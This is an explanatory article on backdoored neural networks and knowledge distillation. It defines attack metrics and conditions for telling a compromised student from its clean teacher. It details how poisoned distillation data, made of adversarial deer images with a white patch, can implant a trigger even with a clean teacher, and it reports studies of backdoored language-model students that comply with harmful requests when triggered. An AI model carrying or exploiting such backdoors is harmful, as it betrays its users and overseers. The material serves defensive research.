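# Backdoored neural networks: telling a compromised student model from its clean teacher

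## Backdoors, triggers and distillation: the basics

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but switches to a behaviour chosen by an attacker when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or property. The attacker usually plants the backdoor during training, and the people who later use the network see a model that passes its tests. In distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network, and the student can end up with a backdoor that the teacher does not have. Anyone who must judge such a student can compare it with a clean model that does the same task, which most people who look for backdoors cannot do. How much this helps depends on what the two models compute and how the student learns from the teacher.

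### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible class. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, deer and frog, and gives a photograph a logit of 4 for deer and 0 for frog. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of deer is 54.6/55.6, or 98.2%, and the probability of frog is 1.8%. The classifier's answer is the most probable class, which here is deer.

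Training changes the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets in the training data. For classifiers the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which for a single labelled picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. If the photograph is labelled "deer", the loss is 0.02 and training barely changes the weights. If it is labelled "frog", the loss is 4.02 and training changes the weights much more to make "frog" more probable, so an attacker who controls some of the labels can use them to influence what the network learns.

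### A white patch that turns deer into frogs

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering a little under 1% of the picture. It is meant to make the classifier label a deer as a frog, and it will serve as the running example.

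The simplest way to plant such a backdoor is to paste the square onto some of the training deer and relabel them as frogs. To fit these poisoned examples, the network has to distinguish them from the deer still labelled deer, and the white square is the easiest difference to learn. Training on pictures without the square doesn't push the network to change its answers. Attackers can also leave the labels correct and alter only the pictures. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach dirty-label poisoning and the second clean-label poisoning.

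Authors compute the poisoning rate differently. Abbasi and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set. Ma and colleagues divide by the number of pictures in the source class, here deer, so their 10% is about 1% of all the training pictures.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used pasting and relabelling in *BadNets*, which set off most of the later research, although a 2020 review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, traces an earlier neural-network backdoor to 2013. Gu and colleagues had in mind users who pay someone else to train their network. With handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner caused the network to give at least 99.9% of triggered digits the attacker's label, while the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With street signs, stickers the size of a Post-it note caused the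 network to classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only that figure would probably have accepted the backdoored network.

### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a tester has a suspect classifier and 2,000 clean test pictures, 200 from each class. The tester runs the classifier on all of them, then pastes the white square onto the 200 deer pictures and runs it on those again. The counts below are invented.

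| Test pictures | Number | Correct answers | Answers "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes, no patch | 2,000 | 1,560 | – |
| Deer only, no patch | 200 | 150 | 6 |
| The same deer, with patch | 200 | 7 | 190 |

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, here 1,560 out of 2,000, or 78%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, the class or response that the attacker wants. This is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the same behaviour, 6 out of 200, or 3%. The conditional gap is the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate, or 92 percentage points.

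A high attack success rate is hard to interpret without the false trigger rate, which measures how often a model shows the harmful behaviour on clean inputs. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of distilling a language model from a backdoored teacher. It defines the conditional gap as the difference between the two rates on pairs of triggered and clean inputs with the same content. Two of the methods gave nearly equal attack success rates, 56.7% and 53.3%, but their false trigger rates were 6.7% and 16.7%, which left gaps of 50.0 and 36.7 points. Much more of the second student's harmful behaviour was unrelated to the trigger.

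*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports the same two rates, calling them "Trigger ASR" and "Clean ASR", for a similar reason. Its test prompts are harmful requests with or without the trigger, and a model that has only become less safe will comply with both. By contrast, in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a student that refused to respond to 99.4% of triggered images and only 1.4% of the matching clean ones, so the trigger accounts for almost all of the refusals.

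The attack success rate also depends on which pictures are tested. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts only pictures that do not already belong to the target class. If our tester had patched all 2,000 pictures, including the 200 frogs, a classifier with no backdoor that recognised 160 of those frogs would have had an attack success rate of at least 8%.

Even with the right pictures, a clean model sometimes gives the trigger's target label. Students that Ma and colleagues distilled from clean data labeled 3% to 4% of patched deer as frogs. In a second experiment, where the trigger was supposed to make models label Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats, one student trained without any poisoned examples still did so for 39% of the patched Chihuahuas. Much of that may be ordinary error, because the two animals are easy to confuse in small pictures. To find out, a tester would need to measure how often the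 student makes the same mistake on unpatched Chihuahuas.

### Kinds of trigger, and two meanings of "hidden"

A white square is a patch trigger. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish patch triggers from faint patterns blended across the whole picture, natural properties such as a pair of glasses, and transformations of the picture itself. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every input. In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase, even an ordinary one. In one example from the language-model experiments, a request with the word "order" got a safe answer, but the same request with "procure" instead did not.

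The phrase "hidden trigger" has two senses in this literature, and they call for different defences. In one, the trigger is hard to notice in the input during an attack. WaNet, an attack that Abbasi and colleagues describe, warps the image so slightly that people do not see the change. The training data also contains the trigger, though someone looking through the data may miss it.

In the other sense, the trigger never appears in the training pictures. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made poisoned pictures that look like ordinary members of the target class and carry the correct label. In the running example, these would be frogs labelled "frog". Inside the network, however, they produce features that resemble those of a patched deer. A network that learns to classify these pictures as frogs also becomes more likely to classify a patched deer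 as a frog. The trigger can still be plainly visible when the attacker uses it, and in these experiments it was a coloured square.

Saha and colleagues tested this on two-class classifiers, adding 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. The poisoned models classified 98.2% of clean pictures correctly, but only 43.7% of patched pictures of the source class, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. With only two classes, any misclassified source picture is assigned to the target class, so the attack success rate was about 56%, well below what the crude method achieved on street signs.

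That experiment retrained only the last layer of an existing network, and the effect weakened when the researchers retrained three layers. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found the attack ineffective against networks trained from scratch, then built the first hidden-trigger attack that works on them. The later attack is the relevant one for distillation when the student starts from random weights, as it often does and as it did in the setting of Ma and colleagues. A search of such a student's training pictures for a repeated patch could find nothing even if the student has a backdoor.

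### How a student learns from its teacher

The usual form of distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who wanted to replace a large, slow model with a small one that takes little compute to run. They started from the observation that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative. Shown a BMW, a good classifier gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", which is information the label "BMW" doesn't contain.

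However, such probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a temperature, τ, before the softmax. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, producing soft outputs. A teacher with logits of 4 for deer and 0 for frog gives deer 98.2% at τ = 1 but 73.1% at τ = 4. The student uses the same temperature during training and τ = 1 afterwards.

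Distillation compares the two sets of soft outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum, over all classes, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The sum is zero when the two models' outputs match exactly and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which differs from the KL divergence by a term that depends only on the teacher. Because the teacher stays fixed, training with either one updates the student in the same way.

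Ma and colleagues combine the teacher's outputs with ordinary labels in one loss:

loss = (1 − λ)·CE + λ·KL

CE is the cross-entropy with the label at temperature 1. KL is the divergence from the teacher's soft outputs at temperature τ, multiplied by τ². The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient from the soft outputs with respect to the student's logits shrinks roughly as 1/τ², so without the factor τ², changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels.

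Let the student give the same photograph, which the distillation data label as a deer, logits of 2 and 0.

| | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities at τ = 4 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Student's probabilities at τ = 4 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Student's probabilities at τ = 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.881, or 0.127. The divergence is 0.731·ln(0.731/0.622) + 0.269·ln(0.269/0.378), about 0.0263, and multiplying by τ² = 16 gives 0.42. With λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.27. Most of the loss comes from the divergence term, because the student already gives the right answer a high probability, but a lower one than the teacher does.

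At λ = 0 the loss has no teacher term, and training is ordinary supervised learning. At λ = 1 it has no label term, so the distillation data (the inputs, and any labels, on which the student learns to match the teacher) need no labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the soft outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, write the loss as CE plus δ times a distillation term, which is equivalent up to overall scale, with δ = λ/(1 − λ). They also describe variants in which the student matches the teacher's internal features, or the relations between examples, as well as the outputs.

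For backdoors, λ matters most where the label and the teacher disagree. If an image of a deer with the trigger patch is labelled "frog", the cross-entropy term pushes the student towards "frog", while a clean teacher pushes it towards "deer". Ma and colleagues still got a backdoor into a clean teacher's student by poisoning the distillation data, so a clean teacher does not guarantee protection.

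Soft outputs can also teach a student about things missing from its data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train a student to recognise handwritten digits. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The contents of the distillation data therefore don't fully predict what the student will do.

Distilling a language model also involves choosing whose text the student learns from. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Fu and colleagues study versions that use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the ordinary KL formula. Ordinary KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so it mainly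 penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely, whereas reverse KL weights it by the student's probability and mainly penalises giving high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely.

### Three uses of "teacher and student"

"Teacher" and "student" have other meanings in two neighbouring fields. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes their use in transfer learning, where the student starts as a copy of all the teacher's layers except the last, gets a new last layer for its own classes, and trains on its own data, often with the early layers frozen. It therefore inherits the teacher's weights, including any latent backdoor an attacker has stored in them. A distilled student need not share any weights with its teacher, or even have the same architecture.

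In statistical theory, the teacher generates data from a ground truth, and the student tries to recover that truth from the data (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015, *Statistical physics of inference*). This teacher defines the truth, so it cannot be wrong about it. In distillation, the teacher is a trained network with errors of its own, and calling it clean means only that it has no backdoor. From here on, "teacher" and "student" refer to the two models in distillation.

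## Deciding what counts as a backdoor that only the student has

To judge a suspect student, a tester needs a definition that measurements can meet or fail. Let S be the student, T its teacher, and R a clean reference student, which the tester distils in the same way from the same teacher on data known to be clean. Let t be the target class and g the trigger function, the rule that adds the trigger to an input. In the running example, g pastes the white square onto a picture and t is "frog". The student has a backdoor that its teacher lacks if four conditions hold for some g and t:

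1. Accuracy condition: the student does its task normally on clean inputs, so Pr[S(x) = y] ≥ Pr[R(x) = y] − ε₁, where y is the correct answer.
2. Trigger condition: the same g sends almost any input to the target, so Pr[S(g(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε₂.
3. Teacher condition: g does not move the teacher, so Pr[T(g(x)) = t] ≤ Pr[T(x) = t] + ε₃.
4. Reference condition: g does not move the clean reference student, so Pr[R(g(x)) = t] ≤ Pr[R(x) = t] + ε₄.

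Each Pr is a probability over randomly chosen clean inputs x, and the tester estimates it by counting. Wherever g appears, x comes only from the classes the attacker wants to change, here deer. Each ε is a tolerance the tester should choose before measuring anything.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write the accuracy and trigger conditions in almost this form. They also call a trigger weak if it raises a clean model's rate of target answers by no more than a small margin. They suggest 0.1, which is a sensible starting value for ε₃ and ε₄. Their accuracy condition uses a fixed threshold, but a comparison with R is more practical. The clean CIFAR-10 students of Ma and colleagues classified only 74% to 77% of pictures correctly, so a threshold of 90% would have excluded every student in that experiment. ε₂ is harder to choose. A value of 0.1 would exclude the hidden-trigger attack of Saha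 and colleagues, which worked on about 56% of pictures, even though few people would want to use the resulting model.

Suppose the tester from the previous section runs the other two models on the same 200 deer images. The teacher labels 2 of them "frog" without the patch and 3 with it, and the reference student labels 7 and 8 (these counts are invented too). Both rates rise by half a percentage point, while the suspect's rises from 3% to 95%. If the reference student's clean accuracy is close to the suspect's 78%, all four conditions hold with every tolerance set to 0.1.

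We must also limit g, or "replace the picture with a photograph of a frog" would be a trigger for every good classifier. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, require g to change the input by at most a small distance, but they note that for some triggers, such as warping, we can't always say what distance is small. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, instead require that a person would still give the original answer for the changed input. This requirement is closer to what matters but impossible to compute, so in practice they also use distances.

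### What each condition keeps out

Without the accuracy condition, a student that answers "frog" to everything would count as backdoored. Something close to this happened when Wang and Zhao reran ADBA, an earlier attack that plants a backdoor in the teacher, on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. One student gave the target answer for 96% of triggered pictures, but it classified only 14% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 65% for a student of a clean teacher. Adding the trigger raised the probability of the target class by less than 9 percentage points, so the student was mostly just broken. Overall accuracy can also hide a fault in a single class. A student that calls every deer a frog loses at most 10 points of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the tester should also check accuracy on deer alone.

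The trigger condition excludes an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, usually by following the model's gradients, that makes the student misclassify one image. An alteration computed for one picture of a deer may not work on another. However, "adjust each picture until S outputs 'frog'" is also a rule, and it would succeed against almost any ordinary classifier. To exclude it, g must work without running the model on each new picture. Triggers can still vary from picture to picture, provided that a fixed function generates them.

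Adversarial examples can still be a clue to a backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples made against backdoored models tended to end up in the attacker's target class. Abad and colleagues measured how a known trigger shifts a backdoored model's internal features on average, then searched for small changes to other pictures that produced the target answer and shifted the features in the same direction. These alternative triggers still worked on more than 90% of pictures after defences had reduced the original trigger to chance level. The success rate alone is weak evidence that the backdoor was still there, since a separate search for each picture can fool clean models too. The shared direction is better evidence. Showing that one g no longer works is therefore only weak evidence that the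 student has no backdoor.

The teacher condition deals with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single small pattern that makes an untampered classifier get most pictures wrong. Wang and Zhao tried ADBA's trigger on clean CIFAR-10 models, where it sent 94% of pictures to the target class in the teacher and 85% to 97% in the students. The rate in students of the backdoored teacher was hardly different, at 90% to 97%. On the ImageNet classes, the trigger affected only about 1% of pictures in clean models. The same method therefore produced a universal perturbation on CIFAR-10 but not on the ImageNet classes, and the attack success rates of the backdoored models would not have shown this. For comparison, Wang and Zhao's own trigger worked on 3% to 5% of pictures in clean CIFAR-10 students and on 61% to nearly 100% in students of a backdoored teacher.

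A pattern that fools every model will normally fail the reference condition as well as the teacher condition. The teacher condition is still needed because a backdoor in the teacher might transfer to S, if S's data contain the trigger, but not to R, whose clean data never contain it. S and R would then behave differently even though the backdoor came from the teacher.

### A clean student that gets 39% of patched Chihuahuas wrong

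Without the reference condition, the tester would have to assume that a clean student never reacts to the trigger. The Chihuahua experiment of Ma and colleagues is a good test of that assumption. They distilled students on ten ImageNet classes, and the table shows the share of patched Chihuahua images that these students labelled "Egyptian cat". The models were ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and DeiTs, which are transformers. λ is again the weight on the teacher's outputs.

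| Teacher and student | λ | Clean student | Poisoned student | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ResNet | 0.5 | 7% | 94% | 87 |
| ResNet, ResNet | 1 | 9% | 90% | 81 |
| ResNet, DeiT | 0.5 | 39% | 98% | 59 |
| ResNet, DeiT | 1 | 19% | 92% | 73 |
| DeiT, DeiT | 0.5 | 29% | 98% | 69 |
| DeiT, DeiT | 1 | 22% | 94% | 72 |

A DeiT student distilled from a ResNet at λ = 0.5, with no poisoned examples in its data, labels 39% of patched Chihuahuas as cats. The same rate in a suspect DeiT student would look like a partly successful attack against an assumed baseline of zero, and almost as bad against the 3% to 4% of the CIFAR-10 students. A baseline from a similar experiment would not work either. With the same ResNet teacher and the same λ, replacing a ResNet student with a DeiT student raised the clean rate from 7% to 39%, and changing λ from 0.5 to 1 then halved it. The reference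 student needs the same architecture and distillation settings as the suspect, and it is better to train several, because students that start from different random weights will not make identical mistakes.

Published definitions don't always include this correction. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) subtracts from the attack success rate only the share of triggered pictures that really belong to the target class. Here the triggered pictures are all Chihuahuas and the target class is Egyptian cat, so nothing would be subtracted, and the clean DeiT student would have an attack success rate of 39%.

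Whether the reference condition holds depends on how many unpatched Chihuahuas the clean student labels as cats, and that figure is missing. The condition holds if it is about 39%. If it is only 5%, the patch raises the rate by 34 points and the condition fails at a tolerance of 0.1. The student's clean accuracy of 82% is consistent with either figure, because mislabeling 39% of one class in ten would account for only 3.9 of the 18 points of error.

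A failure would expose a problem with the definition. The poisoned student would not count as having a backdoor of its own, because the patch also affects clean students, even though its 98% result shows that it has learned something they have not. When the clean baseline is high, the tester should therefore report the difference between the suspect and the reference, here 59 points, along with the verdict.

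### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean model can react to a pattern because of something in ordinary data. Tao and colleagues call this a natural backdoor, and they deliberately define backdoors without regard to where they came from. They searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in each model. One image classifier assigned 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. In a model that judges film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews. The term is disputed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model.

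Natural triggers are usually explained as shortcuts, features that happen to go with a label in the training data and that the model uses in place of the real content. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats planted triggers as shortcuts too, with an attacker supplying the correlation. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies natural triggers in language models for program code. In one example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a snippet containing a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place in a search model's results for "Read credentials from file". "Filename" occurs in 3.7% of the samples in the relevant dataset, so a learned association is plausible. A learned association is less plausible for another trigger in the paper, a long made-up name containing the words "Token" and "Choice", because "Token"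 appears in only two samples of the relevant dataset and "Choice" in none. That trigger may be closer to a universal perturbation, and an optimiser that searches for natural triggers can easily find both shortcuts and universal perturbations.

The teacher and reference conditions exclude many natural triggers, because related models often share them. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers in code models can pass through distillation. Similarly, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that adversarial images made for a teacher fool its distilled student more often than a student trained independently. Adversarial images made for an unrelated network fooled the two students about equally often. The distilled student had picked up its teacher's weaknesses, which is a good reason to distil the reference student from the same teacher instead of using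 any clean model of the right size.

Some natural triggers will meet all four conditions. Suppose the suspect's distillation data came from a website that prints a white logo in the corner of its frog photographs, while the reference student's data came from somewhere else. Even though no one attacked the suspect, it may learn to treat the logo as a sign of a frog, and the other two models will not.

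A student that gives the target answer on any odd input can also meet the four conditions, if the teacher and the reference student are less fragile. The white square causes the target answer, but so would almost any other blemish. The tester can check for this by measuring selectivity, which is the rate of target answers on the exact trigger minus the average rate on similar control patterns, such as a grey square or a white square in a different corner. If 95% of deer become frogs with the white square and 90% with the controls, selectivity is 5 percentage points and general fragility is the likelier explanation. Low selectivity does not rule out a backdoor, however, because Abad and colleagues showed that several different patterns can activate the same one. They also assume that a practical trigger survives small changes such as image compression. The controls should therefore look clearly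 different from the trigger, or they will activate a real backdoor too.

### Why a planted feature can pass for a natural one

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem of natural triggers goes deeper than a few hard cases. Their argument concerns a defender who has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples. It runs as follows:

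1. Every trigger is a feature, in the sense that some function returns 1 for inputs that contain it and 0 for all others.
2. Ordinary data contain features that work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer". A strong effect on the model is therefore no proof of an attack.
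3. An attacker can choose a feature that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet cats and left the labels correct, after which adding a hat to other pictures pushed the model towards "cat". Odd pictures and wrong labels are therefore not necessary for an attack.
4. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so there is no general standard by which a feature is too rare, too strong or too strange to be natural.

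The same dataset could therefore have arisen with or without an attacker, so a detector given only the dataset must return the same result in both cases. Any defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack.

The argument depends mostly on the lack of a formal description. Some triggers, such as hats and antlers, look natural, but many do not. If 500 unrelated photographs of deer all had the same nine white pixels in the corner, most people would suspect tampering. But they would be assuming something about what natural photographs look like, and Khaddaj and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind unavoidable. They find that existing defences also make them, for example that triggers are small or that poisoned examples differ clearly from clean ones in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design an attack that violates it.

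Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes, on examples with that feature, when one more such example is added to the training set. A working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because the trigger has no effect when there are none and changes the output once there are enough. They tested the assumption in eight settings, training 100,000 models for each and knowing which pictures were poisoned. In seven settings, estimated strength ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth the figure was 61%, because each model trained on a random half of the data, which already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more changed nothing. Training on smaller subsets raised the figure to 99%.

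This method will flag antlers if they happen to be a stronger feature than the planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this result because antlers would then be the better trigger. It is less satisfactory for a tester who has to say whether somebody tampered with the data.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a detector that has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, and an attacker who can draw poisoned examples from any sufficiently different distribution. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, detection requires a training set that grows roughly with its square root. There are 256³⁰⁷²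 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size, a number with about 7,400 digits, so no real training set comes close to being large enough. This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work against particular attacks. The result also doesn't apply if poisoned examples could never occur in clean data, which is roughly what people assume about the nine white pixels.

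### What a trusted teacher adds

That theorem still applies when the tester has a clean teacher, because it covers even a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, which could generate unlimited clean data and train its own teacher and reference student. But the teacher lets the tester answer a narrower question, which is whether the student reacts to a feature when the teacher and reference student don't. The tester no longer has to decide whether the feature is natural, and for a given g, a few hundred test pictures are often enough.

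Lukas and Kerschbaum use the same idea without a teacher, comparing a suspect model with a repaired copy of itself. They reason that both remain vulnerable to similar adversarial examples but react differently to a planted trigger, so looking for differences avoids mistaking many ordinary adversarial examples for triggers. A teacher or reference student is a better baseline in one respect, because it never contained the suspect's backdoor, whereas a repaired copy may retain part of it. But separately trained models differ from the suspect in more ways, and some of those differences will be harmless.

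The comparison still needs a candidate g. A tester who doesn't have one must search for one, and the search again requires assumptions about the size and shape of the trigger.

The result also depends on the data used to train the reference student, R. If those data include the same poisoned examples, R may learn the backdoor too. The reference condition will then fail, and the suspect will look no worse than a clean student. Trusted data may also be scarce. Lukas and Kerschbaum assume that the defender has too little to train an accurate model from scratch. A reference student distilled on too few images will make more mistakes, which raises the baseline and can hide a weak backdoor. With plenty of trusted data, the tester can distil a good reference student, but its owner could then use that student instead of the suspect.

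Finally, Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies again to anything in the suspect's distillation data that is missing from the reference student's. If the four conditions hold, the tester can say that the student responds to a trigger that does not affect its teacher or a clean student. To learn whether an attacker added the white square to those frog images or it came from a website's logo, the tester has to find out where the data came from.

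## How poisoned data puts a backdoor in the student of a clean teacher

An attacker who cannot alter the teacher may still be able to poison the distillation data, for instance by adding pictures to a public collection that the student's developer later downloads. Researchers have often assumed that this would fail because a clean teacher doesn't react to the trigger, so its outputs should correct the poisoned labels and the student should learn the right answer.

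*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) also reports some evidence that distillation removes backdoors. A backdoored teacher gave the target answer for 99.8% of triggered pictures. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for clean pictures did so for only 0.2%, with a clean accuracy of 92.5%. However, the student's training data didn't include the trigger, so the student couldn't learn the teacher's response to it. The result is therefore little evidence about the opposite case, where the teacher is clean and the trigger is in the data.

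### When the label and the teacher disagree

Suppose a picture of a deer has the white square in the corner and the label "frog". The student currently gives "frog" a probability of 0.5, while the clean teacher, which does not react to the square, gives it 0.05. The temperature is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Training moves the frog logit against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the logit rises. A negative gradient therefore makes "frog" more probable. For the label term, the gradient is the student's probability minus 1, or −0.5. For the teacher term, Hinton and colleagues derive a similar formula, the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.45 here. Weighting the two terms by 1 − λ and λ gives

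gradient = (1 − λ)·(−0.5) + λ·0.45 = −0.5 + 0.95λ

This is zero near λ = 0.53. Training makes "frog" more probable below that value, where the label has more influence than the teacher, and less probable above it.

As the student's probability q changes during training, the gradient is q − (1 − 0.95λ), so training pushes q towards 1 − 0.95λ on this picture. At λ = 0.5 that value is 0.525, and the student only just classifies the picture as a frog. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.145, and the student in effect does not learn the poisoned label.

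The crossover depends on the temperature. Ma and colleagues mostly used τ = 5. At that temperature, with only two classes, the same probabilities give a crossover near λ = 0.41. Developers who follow the usual advice to put most of the weight on the teacher would set λ well above either figure.

### Pictures that the clean teacher gets wrong

This protection depends on the teacher classifying the poisoned picture as a deer. But an attacker can produce pictures that cause even a clean teacher to make a particular mistake. Ma and colleagues poisoned the data with pictures that look like deer to a person but that the clean teacher classifies as frogs. They added the white square to every picture and kept only those that the teacher still classified as frogs.

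Suppose the teacher gives one of these pictures a frog probability of 0.95. The teacher term now has a gradient of 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, and the total is

gradient = (1 − λ)·(−0.5) + λ·(−0.45) = −0.5 + 0.05λ

No value of λ between 0 and 1 makes this positive. The table compares the two cases.

| λ | Gradient if the teacher gives "frog" 0.05 | Gradient if the teacher gives "frog" 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
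| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.475 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.46 |
| 1 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

At τ = 5 the two-class total becomes roughly −0.5 − 0.22λ, so raising the weight on the teacher would even strengthen the push towards "frog".

At λ = 1 the labels have no effect, and the gradient is still −0.45. Throwing away suspect labels and using only the teacher's outputs would therefore not help the developer, because the teacher would supply the wrong answer again. The attacker then doesn't need to control any labels. Ma and colleagues point out that their attack is also relevant when a developer collects unlabelled pictures from outside and has a teacher label them.

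Inspecting the teacher would not reveal the problem either. It has no backdoor, only the weakness to adversarial examples that ordinary classifiers have.

An attacker can also poison the teacher's outputs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* describes an attack that corrupts only the soft labels and leaves every picture clean. This attack gets past the defence that had reduced the attack success rate to 0.2%. A trustworthy result therefore needs both clean pictures and a clean source of labels.

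### Why the student learns the white square

Ma and colleagues test the student on ordinary pictures of deer with the square pasted on but none of the other changes. The teacher should recognise these pictures as deer. For the backdoor to work, the student must have learned something about the square itself, even though no single poisoned picture requires it to.

This probably happens because the square is the easiest difference to learn, as it is with ordinary poisoned examples. The small changes that mislead the teacher differ from picture to picture, and their effect depends on the teacher's weights, which the student does not share. The square is the same in every poisoned picture and appears in clean ones only by coincidence.

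The idea is older than its use in distillation. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted backdoors using correctly labelled images that they had made hard to classify, so that the model would rely on the trigger, which was easier to learn.

The closest test of this explanation comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled pictures and supplies labels for the rest itself. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, put a trigger on 500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures of the target class, 1% of the training data. They then varied how much they distorted these pictures:

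- With no distortion, the attack worked on 73.7% of test pictures on average, but much less for some target classes than for others.
- With moderate distortion, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 93.6%.
- With strong distortion, the attack failed.

Connor and Emanuele explain the results by saying that the model learns the trigger only if two requirements are met. First, nearly all the poisoned pictures must get the same label, or the trigger doesn't predict anything and the model learns to ignore it. Strong distortion broke this requirement because the model assigned the distorted pictures to many different classes. Second, some of the pictures must be confusing. If they all clearly show the target class, the model can classify them by their ordinary features, and the trigger adds little.

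The poisoned deer pictures meet both requirements. The teacher classifies every one of them as a frog, because Ma and colleagues left out any that it didn't, and their visible content suggests a different class. Distillation also removes a complication that Connor and Emanuele had to deal with, because a fixed teacher gives the same output for the same picture throughout training. In their work, the model's labels changed as it trained, and the backdoor stayed weak for many steps before it suddenly became strong.

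The student might instead fit the poisoned pictures by learning faint frog-like features from the altered deer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial pictures that exploit real statistical features of the data from those that don't. A model trained on the first kind, paired with the wrong labels they produce, should do better than chance on ordinary test pictures, so it must be learning something real about the classes. A student that learned such features from the deer would rely less on the square, and a test with the square alone would show a weak backdoor.

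### How the attack fared as λ changed

Ma and colleagues used three sets of pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has as many pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet that includes Chihuahuas and Egyptian cats. Most teachers and students were ResNets. By default, they used one poisoned picture for every training picture in the source class, a poisoning rate of 100%.

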